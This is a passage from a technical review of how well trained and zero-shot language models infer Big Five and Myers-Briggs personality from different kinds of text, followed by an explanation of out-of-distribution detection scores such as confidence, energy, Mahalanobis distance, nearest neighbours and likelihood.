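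A model with many parameters can fit almost anything, including random labels. One study in the sample reported near-perfect classification of all five traits. This is very hard to believe, because when people take the same questionnaire twice a few weeks apart, their two scores usually correlate at only about 0.67 to 0.85.

After further exclusions, 24 studies remained. They used different metrics, which the reviewers converted to approximate correlations by simulation, assuming that predicted and true scores both follow a bell curve. Excluding a few doubtful outliers, the best correlations with self-reports achieved by 2021 were 0.42 to 0.48, depending on the trait, though this is not a theoretical limit. A model with a correlation of 0.48 would place about 66% of people in the correct half of the population for that trait, compared with 50% by chance. For comparison, two different Big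 Five questionnaires usually correlate at 0.6 to 0.9.

Very few of the studies tested a model on another domain. The reviewers concluded that text models do substantially worse there but still beat a random baseline, which sounds much better than the Swedish result. Their clearest example is An and Levitan's *Lexical And Acoustic Deep Learning Model For Personality Recognition*, which used Facebook updates from the 250-user extract of myPersonality and transcribed interviews with 346 people, in which some answers were lies told for an experiment. Both datasets had self-report labels, split into "high" and "low" at the median.

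On the Facebook updates, the best model trained on Facebook was right 67% of the time, and the best model trained on the interviews was right 60% of the time. On the interviews, a model trained on interviews was right 61% of the time, and one trained on Facebook was right 53% of the time.

The loss of seven or eight percentage points left the transferred models no better than always giving the more common answer for each trait. That strategy would be right about 60% of the time on the Facebook updates and 53% on the interviews. Some answers are more common than others in both datasets, partly because talkative people contribute more examples.

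That may be slightly unfair to them, because someone using a model in a new domain doesn't know which answers are more common there. Guessing the training domain's most common answers would have been right only about 51% of the time in either direction. The model trained on interviews and tested on Facebook was nine percentage points more accurate than this, so it may have picked up something useful. An and Levitan concluded that their models did not generalise well but could still capture some information across datasets. This seems about right, though perhaps a little generous for the model trained on Facebook and tested on interviews.

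The 67% may be too high. An and Levitan kept each speaker's turns together when they split the interviews into training and test sets, but they don't say whether they did the same for Facebook users. If they didn't, leakage between the two sets inflated the 67% and made the loss look larger than it was.

The other evidence in the review is limited. A study of stress and empathy also found that models performed worse when moved between Facebook and Twitter, and that those trained on Twitter transferred better than those trained on Facebook. Another study trained a personality model on Facebook texts and tested it on Twitter, but reported only the squared error, which is hard to interpret without knowing how much the scores varied.

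Much of the contrast between the review's verdict and the Swedish result comes from how the researchers measured performance. Splitting each dataset at its own median removes any difference in average score between the datasets, whereas R² penalises a model heavily for getting the average wrong. A model that guesses at random will also get about 50% accuracy on two categories, but R² has no lower limit. In addition, An and Levitan used self-reports throughout, so their models were tested on a new kind of text but not on a switch from observer ratings to questionnaires. Both studies are consistent with the conclusion that little of what these models learn about personality carries over to another kind of text.

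### Models that read the label

Some models do well within a domain because the writers mention the label the model has to predict. In *Text speaks louder*, Saeteros, Gallardo-Pujol and Ortiz-Martínez (2025) studied a popular dataset of posts by about 8,600 members of Personality Café, a forum for people interested in personality types. Its labels come from the Myers-Briggs system, which sorts people by four either-or choices, such as introversion or extraversion, and gives each combination a four-letter name such as INTJ. Many psychologists doubt the system's validity, but it is far more popular online than the Big Five.

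Forum members often discuss their own types by name. The researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT on the original posts, then repeated the training after replacing every type name and its variants, only 1.6% of the words, with a marker for an unknown word. As a control, they replaced the same share of words at random. The table gives the chance that the model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing would score 0.5.

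| Choice | Original posts | Type names hidden | Random words hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introversion or extraversion | 0.739 | 0.596 | 0.729 |
| Intuition or sensing | 0.735 | 0.565 | 0.751 |
| Feeling or thinking | 0.816 | 0.744 | 0.814 |
| Judging or perceiving | 0.743 | 0.600 | 0.731 |

Hiding the type names removed more than half of the model's lead over guessing for three of the four choices, while hiding random words made almost no difference. The names were an unusually obvious shortcut, and they would almost never appear in a cover letter.

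Even the reduced scores may be too high. Terms from another personality system, such as "7w6", remained in the posts and were among the best signs of extraversion. So was the marker for hidden words, because extraverts' posts had contained more of them. Plain accuracy would have shown little of this. The model was right about introversion or extraversion 83% of the time on the original posts, but the two groups are very unequal in size in such data. In PANDORA, for instance, 79% of the users who gave a Myers-Briggs type were introverts.

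The exception was feeling or thinking, where the model kept most of its lead. The words that mattered included "feel" and "love" for feeling, and "logic" and "argument" for thinking. These are at least related to what the categories are supposed to mean, although people who know their type may also have learned to talk like it.

### Clues that belong to one place

The student essays don't have this problem, and Saeteros and colleagues' models classified 59% to 64% of them correctly, depending on the trait. But many of the useful words were tied to university life. "Sorority" was the word most typical of extraverted writers, and "home", "school" and "class" were typical of students low in openness. Joining a sorority is probably a sign of extraversion in a student, but it can't help a model judge a retired engineer on Reddit, who has no occasion to mention one.

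Other clues look like coincidences. "Squirrel" was among the five words most typical of students low in conscientiousness. But its z-score, which measures how far a difference stands out from chance, was only −1.2, well short of the usual threshold of about 2 in either direction. With thousands of words and fewer than 2,500 essays, some words will correlate with a trait by chance. Testing on new essays would expose most of these coincidences, but "sorority" would remain predictive as long as the essays came from American students.

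A model can also predict a trait from something correlated with it. In PANDORA, women averaged the 44th percentile for agreeableness and men the 39th, so signs of a writer's gender help a little in predicting it. *From prediction to measurement*, a working draft about depression by Plank, Zlomuzica and colleagues, makes the general objection that training rewards a model for using anything that predicts the questionnaire score, including age, income and education. The usual checks may not catch this, because a score that partly measures income can still correlate well with depression. The draft therefore proposes transfer to another domain as a necessary but not sufficient test of whether a model measures the trait itself.

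This seems a sensible test for personality models too, but a failure can also mean that people express the same trait differently in the new setting, or hardly express it at all. A cover letter, for example, may contain little evidence of neuroticism, in which case no model could detect the trait.

### Fewer features, better transfer?

If many of the clues are specific to one kind of text, a model with fewer and more general features might lose less accuracy on another kind. Berggren and colleagues (2024), in the journal *Personality and Individual Differences*, tested this idea on Reddit messages and personal essays. High-dimensional models, which use a very large number of text features, predicted personality best within each domain but did worse across domains than smaller models based on psychological theory.

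A likely explanation is that broad categories of words carry over to a new setting better than single words do. A count of the word "sorority" is useless on Reddit, but a count of all words about friends and social life is still informative. The smaller model is less accurate on the kind of text it was trained on, because it can't use clues specific to that setting.

Transfer depends on the content of the training texts as well as the number of features. Plank and colleagues compared two ways of assessing depression from outpatient care notes, social media posts, and answers to targeted questions. One was supervised training on a language model's high-dimensional representations. The other involved no training on depression scores and measured how close a text was in meaning to the items of a depression questionnaire. The questionnaire method transferred between domains. The supervised models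 transferred only when their training texts were specifically about depressive symptoms, and what those models had learned closely resembled the content of the questionnaire.

Depression may be an easier case than personality, because people asked about their symptoms usually describe them, while few people writing about food describe how conscientious they are. Still, the result suggests that the choice of training text can matter as much as the size of the model. Free-flowing essays and forum arguments contain much that relates to personality only through the writer's circumstances.

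## Do large language models generalise better when inferring personality?

Large language models can infer personality from several kinds of text without training for the task, but their accuracy depends heavily on what people write or talk about. Training them on questionnaire scores usually makes them more accurate on similar texts from similar people. Researchers have hardly tested whether that gain holds for other kinds of text.

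### What a zero-shot model has to go on

In zero-shot use, someone asks a general model to score a writer's traits from a text without showing it any scored examples. The model relies on general knowledge from a vast range of writing, such as the fact that people who dread parties tend to be introverts. Cover letters were outside the Swedish model's training domain, but a zero-shot model has no set of scored training texts to define such a domain. Researchers therefore can't measure how much accuracy it loses outside its domain, and can only compare how well it does on different kinds of text.

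Its accuracy still varies, because some texts contain more evidence about personality than others. Write y for the trait score, x for the text, and E[y|x] for the average score of all the people who might write x. No model of any kind can have a higher R² than this ratio:

Var(E[y|x]) / Var(y)

The ratio is the share of the variation in scores that is associated with differences between texts. If people only ask a chatbot to convert recipes to metric units, calm and anxious users write much the same things, and the ratio is close to zero. It is higher if they describe how they dealt with a recent mistake. So when a zero-shot model does badly on a type of text, either the text contains little evidence of personality or the model uses the evidence poorly.

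Evidence of personality is also spread unevenly within a text. *BIG5-TPoT* (Le, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) selected the passages of student essays closest in meaning to a trait and gave only those to a trained model. This reduced the model's errors.

### Streams of thought, video diaries and questions about jobs

*Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), an early zero-shot test, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to infer personality from Facebook updates. The models' scores correlated with users' own questionnaire scores at 0.29 on average, with individual traits ranging from 0.22 to 0.33. That is within the range that trained models reached on PANDORA, the Reddit dataset, even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had no training for the task.

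The most favourable recent evidence comes from Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. They had seven commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude, score personality from recordings of people saying whatever came to mind and from daily video diaries. The models' scores agreed with self-reports about as well as, or better than, several established benchmarks, such as ratings by people who know the person and purpose-built machine-learning models. The average of the seven models' scores agreed best with self-reports. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, describe the agreement as moderate, by which they mean correlations between 0.3 and 0.5.

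The University of Michigan announced in *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell* that the models often matched people's self-ratings better than friends or relatives do. It added that the study had not tested the models against such judges, so the comparison must rely on other research on other people. The two samples were also small, with just over 160 people in total, and everyone was talking freely about their own life. The models' good results on both kinds of recording are encouraging, but a cover letter differs much more from either kind than the two differ from each other.

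Li (2026), in *The Effect of Prompt Construct Relevance*, inferred personality from less typical material, the answers 133 people gave when a chatbot asked about their vocational interests. Li scored the answers with both established trained models and large language models. The scores agreed with self-reports about as well as scores from purpose-made personality questions do, and sometimes better. The two types of model did equally well on personality. On emotional intelligence, the trained models did worse with the vocational answers than with answers to relevant questions, and the language models handled the vocational answers better.

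This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of trained and general models on an unfamiliar topic, and they performed about equally on personality. But 133 people are too few to detect a modest difference. If the true correlation were 0.35, a sample of that size could easily produce an estimate anywhere from 0.19 to 0.49.

Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026) found in a large sample that the question did matter (*Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*). Prompts written to bring out a particular trait worked better than generic ones, because people's answers then contained more information about that trait. The two findings may be compatible, because asking people which jobs they would enjoy, and why, probably reveals more about their personality than a generic prompt would, even though it isn't a personality test.

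Chawota and colleagues also compared ways of scoring the answers, and found that zero-shot scores agreed least with self-reports and fine-tuned models agreed most. Models trained instead to predict direct evaluations of the answers achieved an average correlation of 0.83. As with the Flickr users, judgements of the material seem easier to predict than self-reports.

### One model in three kinds of conversation

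Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, varied the conversation but kept the model the same. They randomly assigned 566 Americans to one of three GPT-4 chatbots. The first had instructions to work out the user's Big Five traits without revealing this, the second to get to know the user, and the third to be a helpful assistant. Each participant sent 15 messages and then filled in a 60-question personality questionnaire. GPT-4 scored the transcripts afterwards.

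| Chatbot's instructions | Average correlation | Range across traits and user instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Assess personality | 0.443 | 0.245 to 0.640 |
| Get to know the user | 0.218 | 0.066 to 0.373 |
| Be a helpful assistant | 0.117 | −0.004 to 0.209 |

The assessing chatbot accounted for about 20% of the variation in people's scores and the assistant for just over 1%, based on the squared average correlations. Telling users to chat naturally or to use the chatbot however they liked made no significant difference. Because the researchers assigned people at random, the gap must come from the conversations.

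Some of this is probably due to missing evidence rather than a failure to generalise. The assistant asked no personal questions, so even a perfect judge would probably have done worse on its transcripts. Training a model on ordinary chats could show how much evidence of personality they contain. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 users and fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019. According to Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, its accuracy reached up to 60% for traits such as agreeableness and emotional stability. How good that is depends on how many categories there were and how common each was, but the model was still wrong at least 40% of the time on these traits, despite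 being trained on the same kind of chat.

Conversations designed to reveal personality give better results. Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash hold 20 short guided conversations with each of 33 people, on subjects such as a recent mistake or a favour someone had asked of them. The model's scores correlated with those from a questionnaire, with correlations ranging from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. With so few people, the true value for agreeableness could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.64. The model ranked people fairly well on extraversion, but its average score differed significantly from the questionnaire's.

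### What happens without the text?

A model can appear to infer someone's personality while mostly guessing what people in general are like. To test for this, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave GPT-4 and three small open models (Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) the posts of 125 Facebook users from the public myPersonality extract. Each model had to answer a 60-question personality questionnaire as that user would. The models then answered it again without any posts.

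The table gives the average absolute error in trait scores, which run from 1 to 5, for some of the cases. The last column is an estimate of the error from predicting the group's average score for every user. If scores follow a bell curve, this error is about 0.8 times their standard deviation.

| Model and trait | Without posts | With posts | Guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, openness | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
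| GPT-4, agreeableness | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Gemma, openness | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Llama, agreeableness | 1.33 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Mistral, extraversion | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.68 |

The posts sometimes helped, and they helped most where the model's default answers had been poor. But even then, the models did no better than always guessing the group's average, which a real user wouldn't know. GPT-4's average error for openness was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and 1.1 for the least open quarter, as you would expect if it scored nearly everyone as open.

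These errors are consistent with the earlier correlation of 0.29 on Facebook updates. Even with perfect scaling, predictions with that correlation would have a typical error only about 4% lower than a constant guess, since √(1 − 0.29²) is 0.96. A model can therefore rank people slightly better than chance with almost no improvement in its average error. The posts and scores in the myPersonality extract have been public for years, so any of these models may have trained on them, but any benefit was small.

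*Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, is one of the few to test the same zero-shot models on several established datasets. The researchers asked GPT-4 and four small open models whether each trait was present in student essays, Facebook updates and Reddit comments. No combination of model and prompt was consistently reliable, and none beat the best earlier systems trained for the task. The simple prompt made the task harder than necessary by telling the models to judge the text and not the person, although the correct answers came from questionnaires about the person. So did the choice of Reddit texts, half of which had 25 words or fewer.

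The same paper's review of earlier work includes a study by Derner and colleagues, who asked 155 Czech participants for four short texts each: a cover letter, a letter from a holiday, a complaint and an apology. GPT-4 rated the writers low, medium or high on each trait, and did consistently worse than both the writers' partners and outside raters. It often rated writers "high" and rarely "low". A zero-shot model evidently has built-in assumptions, which can be as wrong for a new group of people as the averages a trained model has learned from an old one.

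### Interviews with firefighters, patients and students

The largest contrast between prompting and training comes from a collection of interviews at Kent State University. The first study of these interviews, *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), tested GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 without training them. The best correlation for any trait was 0.25. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini gave nearly the same scores on repeated runs, so it was consistent but mostly wrong. Longer text improved the correlations up to about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of each interview, but using the full transcript didn't improve them further.

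For the 2026 study, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues used 518 of the interviews, with an average length of nearly 3,000 words. The interviewees had also filled in a ten-question personality questionnaire, with two questions per trait. The researchers compared several methods:

- They prompted GPT-5 mini to score each transcript, with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made little difference.
- They trained a small set of added weights in two older open models, LLaMA-2-7B and RoBERTa-base.
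- They turned each transcript into a fixed list of numbers with a pretrained encoder and fitted a linear regression to it.
- They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini twice with identical settings.

The table shows correlations with the self-reports. It includes the setting with the highest single correlation for each of the two open models, and the best encoder overall, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large.

| Method | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
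|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, zero-shot | −0.03 | 0.16 | −0.09 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, added weights | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| RoBERTa-base, added weights | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Encoder and regression | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, first run | −0.09 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, second run | −0.14 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

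GPT-5 mini's scores were also at the wrong level, with an average absolute error above 1.4 for both conscientiousness and agreeableness. This means its average squared error was above 1.96 for both traits, while the variance of the scores it was predicting was 1.69 for conscientiousness and 1.28 for agreeableness. Its R² must therefore have been below −0.15 for conscientiousness and below −0.5 for agreeableness. A general model can do worse on an unfamiliar kind of text than always guessing the average score, as the Swedish model did on cover letters.

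The fine-tuned results are surprisingly good. The highest correlation, 0.718 for conscientiousness, is well above the 0.42 to 0.48 that Novikov and colleagues found credible in their review of older models, and even within the range of correlations between two different Big Five questionnaires filled in by the same person. But the results seem to depend on the details of the analysis. In the version of the paper that Zhu and colleagues first submitted, every correlation was below 0.26, including those from a regression on a smaller OpenAI encoder. In the published version, the same encoder reaches 0.48 for conscientiousness.

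### What the random split leaves unknown

The interviews came from five earlier studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, adults who had been through an injury or other trauma, first-year students, and adults from the local community. Zhu and colleagues pooled all five groups, trained on 80% of the interviews and tested on the remaining 20%, about 104 people. They report no test on a group left out of training, so the 0.718 is a result for new people from the same five groups.

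This matters because the interview questions differed between the studies. The firefighters, for example, talked about frightening calls and how they coped with the work, so a transcript usually shows which group the speaker belongs to. If the groups also differ in their average trait scores, a model can do well by recognising the group, just as the X-ray classifier did by recognising the hospital.

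Suppose two groups of equal size have average conscientiousness scores of 2.5 and 3.5, with a standard deviation of 1 within each. A model that only identifies a person's group and predicts that group's average will have a correlation of 0.45 with the true scores, even though it can't distinguish between people in the same group. For this method to produce a correlation of 0.718, differences between groups would have to make up more than half of all the variation in scores. That seems a lot for a personality trait, so the model probably also learned something besides group membership.

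One of the paper's own checks is consistent with the regression using a simple cue of this kind. Its correlation for conscientiousness was 0.58 when the researchers trained it on only 82 interviews, but 0.48 when they used all 414 training interviews. A model that mainly has to tell firefighters from students doesn't need many examples. The researchers instead suggest that the correlation fell because they had not tuned the regression for each sample size. The published results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

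The researchers could test this fairly easily by holding out each group in turn. Even without new training, they could calculate the correlation within each group, because recognising that people are firefighters doesn't help a model rank them against each other. Zhu and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply equally to any single population, and recommend testing on outside data.

### Life stories from one city

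In *FACET*, Arumugam, Parekh and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of mixed groups by studying a single group. They used life-story interviews with 1,332 people aged 55 to 64 from the St. Louis area, who had all taken the same long questionnaire. They used the language model Mistral-7B, without further training, only to turn the transcripts into numbers. They then combined these numbers with word-category scores from LIWC and a similar list of emotional words, and trained another network on the combined data.

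On 266 people held out from training, R² ranged from 0.008 for neuroticism to 0.328 for openness. Simpler methods did worse on most traits. An ordinary neural network trained on Mistral's numbers had an R² of −0.22 for agreeableness, worse than a constant guess, even though these people were from the same city and age group as the training set. A regression on only the 75 word-category features had a low but positive R² for all five traits.

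Openness was the easiest trait to infer here, although the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini had failed on it completely. The questionnaires may partly explain this difference. The St. Louis participants answered 48 questions per trait, while the Kent State participants answered only two, and the answers to the two openness questions didn't agree well. But another team, which fine-tuned its model on the same St. Louis interviews, found neuroticism and extraversion easiest. So a claim that language models infer a particular trait well may not hold for another method, let alone another population.

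Arumugam and colleagues ask readers to treat their results as within-distribution and warn that the results may not transfer to other ages, populations or kinds of text. The same caution applies to most trained models in this field.

### General ability or task-specific training?

Training clearly helps when scored examples of the right kind of text are available, as Chawota and colleagues found with written answers and Zhu and colleagues found with interviews. Whether it also helps in a new domain depends on what the model learned. It may have learned how conscientious people talk, which should be useful elsewhere. It may also have learned which scores are common on one questionnaire, or what firefighters are like, and neither would be much use for judging cover letters from accountants.

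A zero-shot model isn't trained on examples of the task, so it can't learn shortcuts from them. This is an advantage, but it doesn't make the model's accuracy stable. GPT-4's average correlation ranged from 0.44 when it encouraged people to talk about themselves to 0.12 when it acted as an assistant, and GPT-5 mini's was close to zero on the Kent State interviews. The interview result is more worrying because trained models extracted a good deal of usable information from the interviews. Unless most of that information was about group membership, GPT-5 mini failed to use available evidence.

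None of these studies includes the experiment that would settle the question, which is to fine-tune a language model on one kind of text and then compare it with the same model without fine-tuning on another kind, using the same people and the same questionnaire. Li's comparison comes closest, and its trained and general models did equally well on personality. For now, it is reasonable to expect a general model to depend less on one kind of text than a model trained on a single forum, but not to expect it to be accurate.

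Newer models may change this, since most of the models in these studies are older or much smaller than the best ones now in use. But progress on other tasks doesn't guarantee progress on this one. On the Kent State interviews, GPT-5 mini's best correlation was 0.16, lower than the 0.25 that GPT-4.1 mini had reached a year earlier with slightly different prompts. A better model could infer more from an interview, but some text, such as a request for a recipe, contains little evidence about traits like neuroticism.

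## How can a system detect that an input is unfamiliar?

A system can score every input by how unlike the training data it seems, and flag those with high scores. The score can come from the model's outputs, its internal representation of the input, a separate model of which inputs are common, or disagreement between several models. Each source misses some kinds of unfamiliar input. Two of the best-known detection scores need a value for each class, so they can't be used when the model predicts a number, such as a trait score.

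### Score, threshold, flag

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Developers choose a threshold τ and a score s(x) that should be higher for less familiar inputs. The system treats x as out-of-distribution if s(x) > τ.

Developers can set the threshold using only familiar inputs. For example, they could score 1,000 held-out forum posts, sort the scores from low to high, and use the 950th as τ. The detector will then flag about 5% of new posts from that forum regardless of the score's quality, but a better score lets it flag more cover letters. The posts should be held out of training because a network often fits its training examples unusually closely, so a threshold based on those examples would flag too many ordinary posts.

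In their survey, Lu and colleagues divide detection methods by whether they change how the model is trained. Most of the methods below work on an already trained model. They also separate OOD detection from misclassification detection, which looks for wrong answers on familiar inputs. A low-confidence answer could be a sign of either problem.

### AUROC and FPR95

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If one input in a hundred is unfamiliar, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. Researchers mostly use two other measures.

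AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. Random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Suppose four familiar inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and three unfamiliar ones score 4, 5 and 7. The unfamiliar input has the higher score in 10 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

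FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the system wrongly accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better, and random scores give 95%. The name stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positives", where a "positive" is an input accepted as familiar.

A few odd but familiar inputs can worsen FPR95 much more than AUROC. In the example, accepting all four familiar inputs requires a threshold of at least 6, which also accepts two of the three unfamiliar ones. FPR95 is therefore closer to what a user will experience, at least if the user can tolerate false alarms on 5% of ordinary inputs. Neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, so neither gives the share of flags that will be correct.

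### The highest class probability

The simplest score uses the classifier's confidence:

s(x) = 1 − max p(y|x), where the maximum is over the classes y.

A simple way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to flag those for which a classifier's highest class probability is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested this method on images, text and speech in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. It requires no extra data or training, and it worked better than the raw confidence values would suggest. A digit classifier was 91% confident on average when its input was random noise, yet the AUROC for telling noise from digits was 90%, because the classifier was usually even more confident about real digits.

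Results on text depended on how different the unfamiliar text was. The AUROC was 95% when a classifier of film reviews was tested with product reviews, and 75% when a classifier of newsgroup posts by subject was tested with posts on subjects left out of training. For a model that labelled parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC was 80% with tweets but only 61% with blogs, which are closer in style to newspapers.

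This score has two main weaknesses. Hein and colleagues' noise experiments showed that confidence can be very high for inputs far from the training data. Confidence can also be low for familiar inputs that are hard to classify. For example, a forum post with mixed signs of extraversion should get a probability near 0.5, so a detector based on confidence would flag it along with unfamiliar texts.

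### Energy

Class probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, the raw class scores. Take two inputs with logits (5, 1, 0) and (2, −2, −3). In both cases the top logit leads the others by 4 and 5, so the top probability is the same:

1 / (1 + e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁵) = 0.976

But the first input's logits are all 3 higher, which may mean that the network found stronger evidence for the classes it knows. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information:

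E(x) = −log Σ exp(logit), summed over the classes.

The log of the sum is 5.02 for the first input and 2.02 for the second, so their energies are −5.02 and −2.02. Higher energy means a less familiar input, so a system with a threshold of −3 would accept the first input and flag the second.

The logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the highest logit. This is −5.02 + 5 for the first input and −2.02 + 2 for the second, about −0.02 in both cases. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher top logit, and these differences largely cancel out in the probability. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) applies the same identity to classifiers that sort people's requests by intent.

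In an example from Liu, Owens and colleagues, a classifier of everyday objects gave almost the same confidence to a familiar photograph (1.0) and a picture of a house number (0.99), but their energies differed clearly (−11.19 and −7.11). Across six collections of unfamiliar images, using energy instead of confidence cut this classifier's average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the six collections.

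Energy takes as little computation as confidence, but its theoretical basis is weaker than it may seem. The argument for using it is that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs by raising the logit of the correct class. However, training also lowers the other logits, and adding the same number to all of an input's logits leaves the usual loss unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't directly control the overall level of the logits, which is what energy measures.

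*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison in which the energy score averaged an AUROC of 87% with one image classifier and 71% with another, although both had trained on the same photographs.

Energy doesn't solve the problem of very large inputs either. If the earlier network without bias terms gave logits of 2 and 0 for a single forum post, it would give 20 and 0 for the same post pasted ten times. The energy would fall from −2.1 to −20, so the detector would treat the repeated post as much more familiar than the original.

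### Mahalanobis distance

Other scores ignore the model's answer and measure how far the input's representation is from those of the training examples. Ordinary distance treats every direction alike, although a difference of 2 is unremarkable in a feature that varies widely and extreme in one that hardly varies. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. For a classifier, the steps are:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record each one's representation z, usually from the layer just before the logits.
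2. Calculate the average representation μ_c for each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together.
3. For a new input, calculate (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) for every class and take the smallest value as the score.

When features are uncorrelated, this formula divides each feature's squared difference from the class average by that feature's variance and adds up the results. If one feature has a variance of 4 and another has a variance of 0.25, an input that differs from the class average by 2 in only the first feature scores 4/4 = 1, while one that differs by 2 in only the second scores 4/0.25 = 16.

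*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) calculates this distance at several layers and combines the results using fitted weights. It also changes each input very slightly to bring it closer to the nearest class before measuring the final distance.

The method assumes that each class forms an oval cloud in the representation, and that all the clouds have the same shape. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains that researchers use one covariance matrix for all the classes because there are usually too few examples to estimate one for each. A representation of 768 numbers, a common size for language models, has a covariance matrix with 295,296 distinct entries. If there are fewer examples than features, the estimated matrix has no inverse.

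### Distance to the k-th nearest training example

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoids assumptions about the shape of the clouds. It scales every representation to length 1, measures the distance from the new input to each training example, and uses the k-th smallest distance as the score:

s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖, where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest training representation.

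With k = 1, a single mislabelled or highly unusual training example can make a strange input look familiar. With a larger k, an input looks familiar only if it is similar to several training examples. The familiarity measure of Pizzochero and Ratti is closely related, but it averages the distances to the k nearest examples instead of using only the distance to the k-th.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the threshold from a chosen false-alarm rate α. It calculates the score for each of n reference examples, sorts the scores, and takes the one at position n(1 − α). With 2,000 examples and α = 1%, the threshold is the 1,980th score.

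The system has to store the training representations and search them for every new input, which can be slow for a large dataset. Scaling the representations to length 1 also removes information about their size. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs had smaller representations, but after scaling, the system could detect such inputs only if the direction of their representations had changed too.

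Both distance methods depend on what the network has learned to represent. In the experiment by Li, Lu and colleagues, the classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks represented dogs much like cats, so measuring distances more carefully could not have separated dogs from cats.

### The likelihood of the input

If unfamiliar inputs are those that the training distribution rarely produces, a system can try to detect them by estimating that distribution and flagging inputs with low probability density. A generative model learns the density p(x) from unlabelled examples, and each input's unfamiliarity score is −log p(x). This approach doesn't depend on the prediction model or its task.

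Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that using density to detect unfamiliar inputs can fail completely. They trained Glow, a generative model that calculates densities exactly, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the density Glow gave to new CIFAR-10 photographs and to pictures of house numbers. They used bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower number means the model treats the image as more likely.

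| Glow trained on | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | New animals and vehicles | 3.464 |
| Animals and vehicles | House numbers | 2.389 |
| Clothing | New clothing | 2.958 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.833 |

Glow assigned a higher density to the house numbers than to the kind of photograph it had trained on. The average difference was 1.075 bits per value, and each image has 3,072 values, so the density of a typical house number was about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical photograph. The whole distribution had shifted, so the result was not caused by a few outliers. Two other kinds of generative model behaved in the same way, and stopping Glow's training early did not help. A model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher density to the photographs.

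For a simplified version of Glow, the researchers traced the effect partly to the variance of the data. Suppose a model has correctly learned that its training data follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It assigns new data from the same source an average log density of −1.42. Foreign data with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of only 0.1 get an average log density of −0.92, because they all lie near the peak. In an image with thousands of values, these small differences add up to a very large one. The foreign images lie where the density is highest, even though the training source would almost never produce an image with so little variation.

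So even a well-trained model can fail this way. The failure also illustrates why Li, Lu and colleagues recommend comparing an input's densities under two distributions. Likelihood can still work well when the new data are less predictable to the model, as with the Yelp reviews in the study by Arora, Huang and He.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

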